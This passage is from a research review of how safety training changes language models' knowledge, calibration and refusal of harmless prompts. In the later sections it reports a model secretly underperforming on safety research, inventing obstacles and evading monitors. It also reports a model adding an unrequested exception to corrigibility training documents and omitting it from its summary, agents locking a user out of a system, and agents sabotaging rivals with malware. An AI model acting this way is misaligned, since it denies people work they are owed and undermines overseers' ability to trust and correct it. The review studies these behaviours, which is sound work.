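4. See how far this moves the model's verdict from "false" towards "true".

Repeating this for every position gives a map of where the model uses the fact. The maps for the Llama base model and the finished assistant were almost identical, with correlations between 0.98 and 0.998 across seven sets of statements. The same was true after SFT alone.

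Du and colleagues then swapped activations between the base model and the assistant. The base model's activations nearly always worked in the assistant, but the assistant's often failed in the base model. Training therefore seems to have kept the old way of representing these facts and added new ways.

They also compared the base model and the assistant on the direction in their activations that separates true statements from false ones. On six test sets, a simple classifier that learned this direction from the base model was at most 2.3 points less accurate on the assistant than one trained on the assistant itself, and it was sometimes more accurate. The refusal direction, however, had changed a great deal. One would expect this pattern if training changed what the model declines to say but left its knowledge in place.

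The correlations of 0.99 are weaker evidence about storage than they appear. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues set the lower half of the range of values to zero, which removes many small differences. The maps are also averages, in one case over 238 pairs of statements about cities. If training had erased the facts about ten of those cities, the map would be nearly the same. The statements concern simple, well-known facts, which are probably the last that a model would forget. The assistants had also been through a good deal of other training, so none of the comparisons isolates safety training, but whatever safety data they saw did not disturb these facts much.

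### Changes in confidence

Du and colleagues could not explain why assistants assign probabilities differently from base models. They suspected a group of neurons in the last layer that make a model's probabilities more or less spread out without changing their order. But these neurons were largely the same before and after training, so they can't account for the difference.

The change matters here because reading the probabilities behind a refusal only works if they still mean something. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it gets about 80% of answers right when it is 80% confident. The usual measure sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the mismatch:

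$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{\text{groups}} (\text{share of answers}) \times |\text{accuracy} - \text{confidence}|$$

If a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 50% right, its error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and much less so afterwards. The pattern is widespread, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reports that instruction tuning and RL from human feedback make calibration worse even when they improve accuracy. One likely cause, described in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), is that the models that grade replies during RL often give confident replies higher scores, whether or not they are right.

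*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five pairs of base models and assistants on 22,267 factual questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, calibration error rose from 0.018 in the base model to 0.262 in the assistant, and the number of wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence rose from 38 to 596. Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points in all five pairs.

These results are the best evidence here against the idea that a model always retains the right answer internally. When an assistant was confidently wrong, the right answer was rarely its leading candidate at any layer, and in more than a third of cases it ranked below fiftieth. Classifiers trained on the activations didn't find it either. But Huang, Li and colleagues chose these cases because the model was confident and wrong, and the right answer was the leading candidate just as rarely when the base model was confidently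 wrong. The model may never have learned many of these facts. Showing erasure would require questions that the base model reliably answered correctly.

The training method seems to affect a model's confidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that SFT on correct answers left a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model well calibrated, while DPO and RL on the same tasks made its calibration worse. None of these studies trained only on refusals, so it is unknown how much safety training contributes.

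### Recognising an answer without producing it

Much of the case for withheld knowledge rests on the difference between recalling a fact and recognising it. A model may fail to name the half-life of polonium-210 but pick 138 days from a list. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measures how common this is in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

A fact counted as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original text leading up to it. It counted as known only if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, two of them reversed. (The reverse of asking where Oasis played their first show is asking which band played its first show at that club.) The strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 25–33% of them. Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts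 that they had failed to recall. Reversed questions were harder to answer from memory but no harder as multiple choice.

A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a fact, even when the model has no reason to refuse. Calderon and colleagues did not compare models before and after training, but two other studies did, and both found that recall declined much more than recognition.

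In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models on multiple-choice medical questions. They then tested the models' general knowledge with TriviaQA, which asks for short answers from memory, and the non-medical subjects in MMLU.

| Model | TriviaQA before | TriviaQA after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0 | 44.0 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
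| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 33.0 | 23.3 | 73.3 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 30.6 | 1.0 | 66.7 | 67.5 |

TriviaQA and MMLU cover different material, so the team also tested the same facts with both recall and multiple-choice questions. Recall accuracy fell from 63.1% to 43.8% after training, while multiple-choice scores hardly changed. The team then read 300 answers to questions that a model had got right before training and wrong after it. Of these, 77% were marked wrong because of wordiness or format, since the marking accepted only an exact match. Putting four examples in the prompt recovered correct answers to 90% of the 300 questions.

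In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) found a similar split after training three models on short answers about engineering or biomedicine. Scores fell by an average of 35 points on four tests that require a written answer, but by only 0.4 on MMLU, which they scored from the probabilities of the answer options. The training had mostly taught the models to be brief. Typical replies to one instruction-following test shrank from 190 words to 20, and the models that shortened their replies most also lost the most accuracy.

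Fine-tuning can also make a model forget facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) trains models on a mixture of facts they know and facts they don't, then tests them on well-known facts outside that mixture. It attributes the resulting errors to forgetting caused by learning the new facts. Refusals teach a model almost no new facts, so safety training should cause less forgetting of this kind.

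### The fall on SimpleQA

The same split appeared when Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples. The model's score on MMLU, which tests recognition, fell only 2%, from 73.5 to 72.0, but its score on SimpleQA, which tests recall, fell by about three quarters, from 3.33 to 0.79.

The model's score was low even before training. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, built SimpleQA from questions that were difficult for GPT-4, so a 7-billion-parameter model has little chance of doing well. The test has 4,326 questions, according to *HalluLens* (2025). If Sun and colleagues used all of them, the scores correspond to about 144 right answers before training and 34 after. The net loss of 110 is too large to attribute to the choice of questions, since it is more than eight standard errors even if all 34 later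 right answers were on questions the model had previously missed. But the model could lose right answers only on the roughly 3% of questions it had answered correctly before training.

There are three main explanations:

- **Lost facts.** The questions are obscure, and a model may hold such facts so weakly that a small change to the weights removes them. MMLU could miss this, because a model can often rule out wrong options with only part of the knowledge.
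- **More declining.** SimpleQA gives no credit for a question that the model doesn't attempt. A model fresh from 10,000 safety examples may decline more often, even on harmless questions about football results.
- **Changed style.** The model may now hedge. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the test, a reply that offers several candidates without choosing one counts as not attempted.

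Other results from Sun and colleagues suggest that lost facts are less likely to be the main cause. The table shows SimpleQA results, with MMLU for comparison. "General data" marks the runs that mixed in 10,000 ordinary examples.

| Model and training | SimpleQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, starting model | 3.33 | 73.5 |
| Qwen, safety SFT | 0.79 | 72.0 |
| Qwen, safety SFT with general data | 3.47 | 69.9 |
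| Qwen, safety SFT then DPO, both with LoRA | 0.00 | 64.8 |
| Llama, starting model | 1.90 | 71.1 |
| Llama, safety SFT | 0.72 | 70.0 |
| Llama, safety SFT with general data | 3.54 | 67.4 |

Adding general data returned Qwen's SimpleQA score to its original level, though its MMLU score fell further. Llama's SimpleQA score rose to nearly double its original level. Ten thousand ordinary instructions are unlikely to contain the answers to many obscure questions, so Llama probably already knew some facts that it wasn't giving. Some of the gain could also come from lucky guesses, since the model attempts more questions. Either way, the score seems to depend heavily on whether the model attempts an answer.

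The row with 0.00 is even harder to explain by forgetting. That Qwen model still answered 65% of MMLU correctly, but none of SimpleQA. A model that had forgotten much but still attempted every question should have got a few right by luck. The Qwen model also had a perfect StrongReject score, which would fit a model that now declines almost everything.

A change in style probably explains less here than it did in *Knowing but Not Saying*, because SimpleQA's graders accept a right answer inside a longer reply and ignore differences in wording, while exact matching does neither. The model could still lose credit for heavy hedging.

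### How to decide between the explanations

The published scores don't separate wrong answers from refusals. Separating them is the first step, but it would not show whether knowledge was erased or withheld, since a model may decline a question because it no longer knows the answer. The researcher also has to test whether the model still has the knowledge.

The place to look is the set of questions that the starting model got right and the safety-trained model did not. The researcher would first ask the starting model each question several times and keep only those it usually answers correctly, which removes most lucky guesses. The next step would be to put each remaining question to the safety-trained model in other forms:

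| Test on the same question | If the fact is lost | If the model declines | If the style has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Wrong answer, or "I don't know" | Refusal | Several candidates, or an unclear answer |
| Four options of the same type | About 25% right | Mostly right | Mostly right |
| Ranking the right answer against plausible wrong ones | No better than chance | Right answer first | Right answer first |
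| Examples of direct answers in the prompt | Still wrong | Often right | Mostly right |

The wrong options in the multiple-choice test need to be as plausible as the right one. If the answer is 1974, the others should be nearby years, so that general knowledge doesn't give it away. The researcher can also correct for guessing. A model that answered 85% of four-option questions correctly would probably know about 80% of the answers, because (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.80.

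Another test is to supply the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses this test to study failures of recall. It compares the correct first token with incorrect ones that were equally likely and begin an answer of the same type. If the model completes the name only after the correct token, it had more than a general idea of the answer. The test is well suited to safety training because the supplied token also gets the model past the point where it would normally begin a refusal.

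Researchers should also run all of this on a control copy trained on neutral data, since medical training produced a similar drop in Qwen's recall without teaching any refusals. About 144 questions are enough to tell whether most of the facts survived, but they cover the most obscure facts the model knows, which may also be the most fragile. Researchers should therefore add an easier test, on which the starting model gets half the questions right, so that a loss of ordinary knowledge could be detected.

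## Whether the change stays with harmful requests

Safety training can preserve a model's abilities and knowledge but still make it less useful if it starts refusing requests it should answer. The model may also do a task badly without indicating this in its answer, or act against the user. Ordinary refusal tests miss these last two failures because they count only refusals.

### Killing a Python process

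A programmer who asks "How can I kill a Python process?" wants to stop a running program. But the question shares most of its words with "How can I kill a person?", so a model that has learned to refuse the second question may also refuse the first.

Bianchi and colleagues found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that adding a few hundred safety examples made the model much safer. With too many, it refused safe prompts that superficially resembled unsafe ones, although its scores on science and common sense hardly changed. A developer who looked only at those scores would have concluded that the extra examples did no harm.

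Gradients help explain both the problem and the usual remedy. Lu and colleagues found that harmful and harmful-sounding prompts push the weights in very similar directions. Suppose a model has two weights. The direction that makes refusal more likely is (5, 1) for the question about a person and (5, −1) for the question about Python.

- Training only on the first question moves the weights along (5, 1). Refusal of that question rises by 5 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 26 units, and refusal of the Python question by 5 × 5 − 1 × 1 = 24.
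- Training the model to answer the Python question at the same time subtracts (5, −1), which leaves (0, 2). Refusal of the first question rises by 2 units, and refusal of the Python question falls by 2.

Adding the harmless question cancels what it has in common with the harmful request, so the model has to learn from the difference between them. That difference is small, so the model learns more slowly. Harmless questions are also protected from the change only if they are similar to those in the training data.

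### Tests built from lookalikes

XSTest was an early attempt to measure systematically how often models refuse safe prompts. Röttger and colleagues wrote 25 safe prompts for each of ten types, including words with two meanings ("execute a plan"), figures of speech ("kill time"), harmless targets ("kill weeds"), definitions, historical events and private facts about fictional characters. People labelled every reply.

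The prompt types show what triggers a refusal. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, did worst when a violent phrase appeared in an obviously safe setting, such as a video game. It fully refused 24 of those 25 prompts and partly refused the other. When asked how to kill someone in Call of Duty, it acknowledged that this was a game and refused anyway. Röttger and colleagues concluded that models were too sensitive to particular words. That explanation fits Llama 2 better than GPT-4, which fully refused only 6.4% of the safe prompts. Nearly all of the prompts it refused were about the private details of fictional characters. GPT-4 seems to have learned to protect private details without checking whether the person existed.

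Most models now do well on Röttger and colleagues' XSTest. A Stanford database with 81 models' answers to its prompts marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from better ones. It can still reveal a gross failure, as it did with RealSafe-R1.

A larger and harder test came from Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*. They automated the writing of lookalikes:

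1. A language model with few safety restrictions, Mixtral, wrote harmful prompts in ten categories.
2. The same model rewrote each one as five prompts that should be harmless but still likely to provoke a refusal. For example, a prompt about killing someone could become a request to describe how to make a realistic prop knife for a play.
3. Three other models voted on whether each result was really harmless, and the majority decided.

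This produced 80,000 harmless prompts. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of them and an early version of GPT-3.5 refused 49%. Cui and colleagues also picked out about 1,000 hard prompts, each refused by at least three leading models, and added 600 harmful prompts to detect models that answer everything.

In a check against experts, the vote passed 96% of the safe prompts and 16% of the harmful ones. If a tenth of the prompts were harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of those that passed would still be harmful, or some 1,450 out of 80,000. These would tend to be in the hard set, because it consists of prompts that models refuse.

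The choice of voters also affects which models look overcautious. Cui and colleagues left Claude 3 Opus out of the vote because its judgements were too conservative, and found that Claude models refused harmless prompts most often. They argue that a model's skill as a judge is separate from its safety training, but if Claude 3 Opus had voted, some of those prompts wouldn't have counted as harmless.

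### A lower threshold or better recognition

Among the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the two refusal rates put the models in the same order.

One way to interpret this is to imagine that a model gives each request a danger score and refuses everything above a threshold. Safety training could lower the threshold, which adds refusals of both kinds, or it could help the model tell the two kinds apart. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, distinguishes these with

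$$d' = z(\text{share of harmful refused}) - z(\text{share of harmless refused})$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. With some invented figures:

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 60% | 5% | 1.9 |
| After, with a lower threshold | 90% | 25% | 2.0 |
| After, with better recognition | 90% | 5% | 2.9 |

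Both trained models refuse 90% of harmful requests. The one with the lower threshold is hardly better than before at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and it reaches that rate by also refusing more harmless requests. One would expect a correlation like 0.89 if models differed mainly in their thresholds.

However, the correlation doesn't show that safety training moves the threshold, since the 32 models also differ in size, data and other choices their developers made. There are signs that the trade-off can improve. Cui and colleagues found that newer models usually refused fewer harmless prompts than their predecessors. This wasn't clearly an improvement for GPT-3.5, because its later versions also refused fewer harmful prompts.

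### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The most recent comparison of this kind is the Safety Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), it combines five tests. Four are adapted from the public tests FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the company's own and checks whether refusals hold up against common ways of getting round them.

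*FORTRESS* (2025) tests models on serious hazards using 500 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless counterpart. Experts in attacking models wrote the prompts, along with four to seven questions for each harmful one to judge how dangerous a reply is. Graders therefore don't have to rely on whether the reply sounds like a refusal.

The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, such as child abuse, help with suicide, and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Artificial Analysis deliberately left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends on context. This makes the harmful half of the test easy to defend, but developers can learn little from it about dual-use requests, such as the one about igniting a firework display, where they most need to know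 whether refusals have spread.

Offensive hacking is included, but the line there is less clear than the index's description suggests. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer asked Claude Code to look for security weaknesses in a product the engineer was building. It found one that needed only a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped it. The engineer could apply for an exemption, but this would take several working days and require an identity document. As techtipsy points out, criminals can use an open model with its refusals removed. This is one angry account, and it doesn't settle whether the model refused or a separate classifier blocked the work, though the result was the same for the engineer.

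### What a single score hides

To avoid rewarding blanket refusal, the index combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones answered. It uses a weighted mean in which refusals count for more. Suppose refusals had a weight of 0.6:

$$\text{score} = 0.6 \times \text{harmful refused} + 0.4 \times \text{harmless answered}$$

Very different models could then get the same score.

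| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 75% | 100% | 85 |
| Balanced | 85% | 85% | 85 |
| Strict | 95% | 70% | 85 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 60 |

If safety training turned the permissive model into the strict one, the score would not change, even though the model would refuse 30% of harmless requests. With these weights, refusing one more percentage point of harmful requests offsets refusing 1.5 more points of harmless ones. That trade-off may be reasonable when the harm is a nerve agent, but it is a value judgement, and a user who works in toxicology might weigh the two differently. Evaluators should therefore report the two shares separately, and ideally by subject.

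Counting the pairs in which a model refuses the harmful prompt and answers its harmless counterpart would show how often it distinguishes the two. The separate refusal and answer rates give only a range. A model that refuses 90% of harmful prompts and answers 80% of their counterparts could handle both correctly in anywhere from 70% to 80% of pairs.

A ranking of models also can't show what safety training did to any of them. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their makers' own services and runs open models locally without safety classifiers, to imitate what a motivated attacker could do. This is sensible for someone choosing a model, but it means that a proprietary model's score can include the effect of a classifier, while an open model's score reflects only its weights. Two models at opposite ends of the list may have had the same safety training. Measuring spillover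 would require comparing a model before and after safety training, with a neutral control and any classifiers switched off throughout.

### Rewarding answers as well as refusals

Some training methods try to improve both the refusal of harmful requests and the answering of harmless ones. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *AlphaAlign* that models gain a good sense of what is harmful from pretraining, but that ordinary refusal training fails to use it. They instruct the model to reason about whether a request is safe before it answers, and then train it with RL. The only labels they need are whether each prompt is harmful.

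The model earns points for using the required format on every prompt. It also earns points for refusing harmful prompts and loses points for refusing harmless ones. A separate grader compares its replies to the same harmless prompt, and a reply earns a bonus only if it is more helpful than average.

Suppose the format and the refusal are worth one point each, and the model writes four replies to the Python question. The grader gives two good answers 6 each, and gives a vague answer and a refusal 2 each. The average is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so each good answer is one standard deviation above average and earns a bonus of 1.

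| Reply | Format | Refusal | Helpfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, I can't comply" | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Vague answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct command | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The bonus is never negative, so a poor but honest attempt always scores higher than a refusal. Zhang and colleagues chose this to keep the helpfulness score from interfering with the safety score. They report that after fewer than 200 training steps, models refused more harmful prompts, including unfamiliar jailbreaks, and fewer harmless ones, while their instruction following and mathematics stayed the same or improved. If so, AlphaAlign made the models better at recognizing harmful prompts and did not just change their threshold for refusing.

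The reward has some gaps. The software detects refusals by matching replies against a list of stock phrases, so a model could avoid the penalty by refusing in unusual words, although the helpfulness grader would probably give such a reply a low score. On a harmful prompt, a safe partial answer earns no more than harmful help, because neither is a refusal, whereas safe-completion training rewards the safe answer more. Every prompt must also be labelled harmful or harmless, which works for the Python question but not for a question about drug chemistry that could come from a student or a methamphetamine cook. A fall in over-refusal is also less surprising when the training penalises it directly, so the best test would use lookalike prompts that differ from any in the training data.

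### Worse work without a refusal

Most tests of over-refusal would miss a model that accepts a task and then does it badly. OpenAI reported such a case in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they asked it for help with safety research.

To measure this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were framed as safety research, and about 16% when they were framed as research on making models more capable. Since the tasks matched, a lack of skill can't explain the difference. The model's output rarely indicated that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect it.

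One possible explanation is that refusal training had spread, so that the model partly refused requests that resembled misuse. Some of the evidence fits. The drop was associated with the model's expressed ethical doubts, and safety research often involves tasks that a model has learned to avoid, such as teaching another model to evade its monitors. OpenAI says that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right.

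But OpenAI did not find the cause. The gap grew during RL, when a model trained at this scale learns many things besides refusing. The comparison changed how the task was framed, not how the model was trained. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, although it presumably had refusal training too. Refusal training could therefore be at most one part of the explanation.

*Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (Lundqvist, 2026) describes something similar with a different model, Claude Opus 5.5. Lundqvist was using Claude to write training documents that would make another model accept human correction, even in extreme cases. Claude added an unrequested exception that let a model decline to carry out a change it found abhorrent, and Claude's summary of the instructions left the exception out. The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining at any dose of the documents, although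 the same technique worked for other unlikely beliefs.

Lundqvist suspects that the exception came from Claude's constitution, which lets Claude act as a conscientious objector, and that a worry about jailbreaks made Claude more likely to add it. When pressed, Claude gave a more innocent explanation, saying it had probably copied a common form of the rule to make the documents realistic. A model's account of its own motives is weak evidence. In another session, Claude objected openly to a related request and went ahead once Lundqvist explained the reason for it, so it didn't always hide its reservations.

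### The argument that safeguards cause misalignment

In November 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong made a much stronger claim about spillover. The author, simeon_c (2026), in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, was responding to an episode in which a group of AI agents locked the author's cofounder out of their company's system. The post attributes this directly to the model's safeguards against misuse, in three steps:

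1. Developers train models to withstand skilled and persistent attempts to extract forbidden help, far beyond what any person could withstand.
2. Because attackers disguise their requests, a model can resist them only by treating anything remotely connected with the forbidden subject as suspect.
3. That suspicion distorts how the model behaves towards honest users who work near the subject, to the point of acting against them.

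The post claims that hardening a model against jailbreaks on one subject makes it misaligned on related subjects, with a weaker effect on less related ones. It compares the result to trauma and paranoia. simeon_c holds more tentatively that separate filters could do the same, because a filter that ends an agent's run gives the agent something to avoid. The post recommends removing most safeguards on cybersecurity. For biology, it recommends removing the safeguards trained into the model but keeping the classifiers for biological weapons.

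The best reply is *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026), a post that appeared four days later and discusses the same episode without mentioning this argument. It calls safeguards absolutely necessary and faults how a model carries out a refusal. A model should stop and say that it can't continue, and the company that provides the model should decide on any further step, such as banning the account. Locking a user out is a different act from refusing, and it stops few criminals, since they can run an agent where it has nothing to lock.

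Security is another reason for this, because an outsider can supply anything that triggers a refusal. If an agent locks out users who appear to be doing something terrible, an attacker can get an innocent user locked out by planting an incriminating file. In hadad's example, a false alarm during routine maintenance leads an agent to lock a hospital's medical records in the middle of critical procedures. The staff can't persuade the agent to relent, because developers train models to resist persuasive explanations, which jailbreakers also use.

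That last detail gives some support to the other side, because resistance to jailbreaks makes the false alarm harder to correct, even though it may not cause it. The two posts also agree that what a model learns about refusing can spread. hadad expects a model that learns to sabotage users in special cases to do it in other cases too. The posts disagree about whether a model can learn to refuse very firmly without learning that habit. If it can, developers can keep the safeguards and train the model to refuse plainly.

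The lock-out is poor evidence for the stronger claim because it has other possible causes. *Anthropic Claude Agents Wage Malware 'Turf War'* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Claude agents sabotaged their rivals and escalated to self-replicating malware in Anthropic's controlled tests of conflict between agents. Competition between agents can therefore lead to sabotage, and the lock-out also involved several agents. Such incidents may also be more common in computer security because agents doing that work have the permissions needed to lock someone out.

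Removing safeguards may not solve the problem either, since some models in *Mis-generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning* began to express disturbing goals after learning to comply with harmful requests. These models were trained to stop refusing, which is different from never having been trained to refuse, but the result shows that a model that doesn't refuse isn't guaranteed to behave well towards users.

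### Evidence that would connect them

Two of the experiments that simeon_c proposes would test the causal claim. One gives a model a series of tasks ordered from close to hacking to obviously unrelated, and measures how often it acts against the user at each distance. The other combines models that have stronger or weaker built-in safeguards with filters that are more or less strict. (A third proposal, to count what share of recent attacks used proprietary models, bears on whether the safeguards are worth having, not on what they do to behaviour.)

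The series of tasks can't settle the matter alone, because tasks near hacking differ in other ways, including the permissions they involve and the moral questions they raise. A developer could fix this by training four copies of one checkpoint:

- **Neutral:** no safety examples.
- **Plain refusals:** ordinary refusals of harmful requests.
- **Hardened refusals:** the same, plus training against jailbreaks.
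- **Hardened refusals with a plain stop:** the same again, plus examples in which an agent stops, explains why and leaves the user's system alone.

All four copies would then go through the same RL and tasks, with the same permissions. If simeon_c is right, the copy with hardened refusals will lock users out or sabotage them more often than the neutral copy, especially on tasks near hacking. If hadad is right, the copy that learned to stop plainly will resist jailbreaks as well as the hardened copy without locking users out or sabotaging them. If the neutral copy behaves as badly as the hardened one, something other than the hardened refusals is the cause.

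The same copies could show whether refusal training contributed to the gap that OpenAI found. With each copy's gap defined as the share of items completed under the capabilities framing minus the share under the safety framing, the contribution is

$$\text{gap}_{\text{refusals}} - \text{gap}_{\text{neutral}}$$

For example, if the gap were 6 points with refusal training and 5 without it, refusal training would account for only 1 point. The test would have to be large, because with 1,000 independent graded items under each framing, completed at about the rates OpenAI reported, the 95% interval for the difference between the two gaps extends roughly 4 points either way. A test of that size could detect the gap disappearing without refusal training, but not shrinking by half. Four times as many items would reduce the margin to about 2 points.

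Researchers should also record how each copy fails. If refusal training turned silent underperformance into open refusals, the completion rate might stay at 10%, but the user would know that the model had not done the work.
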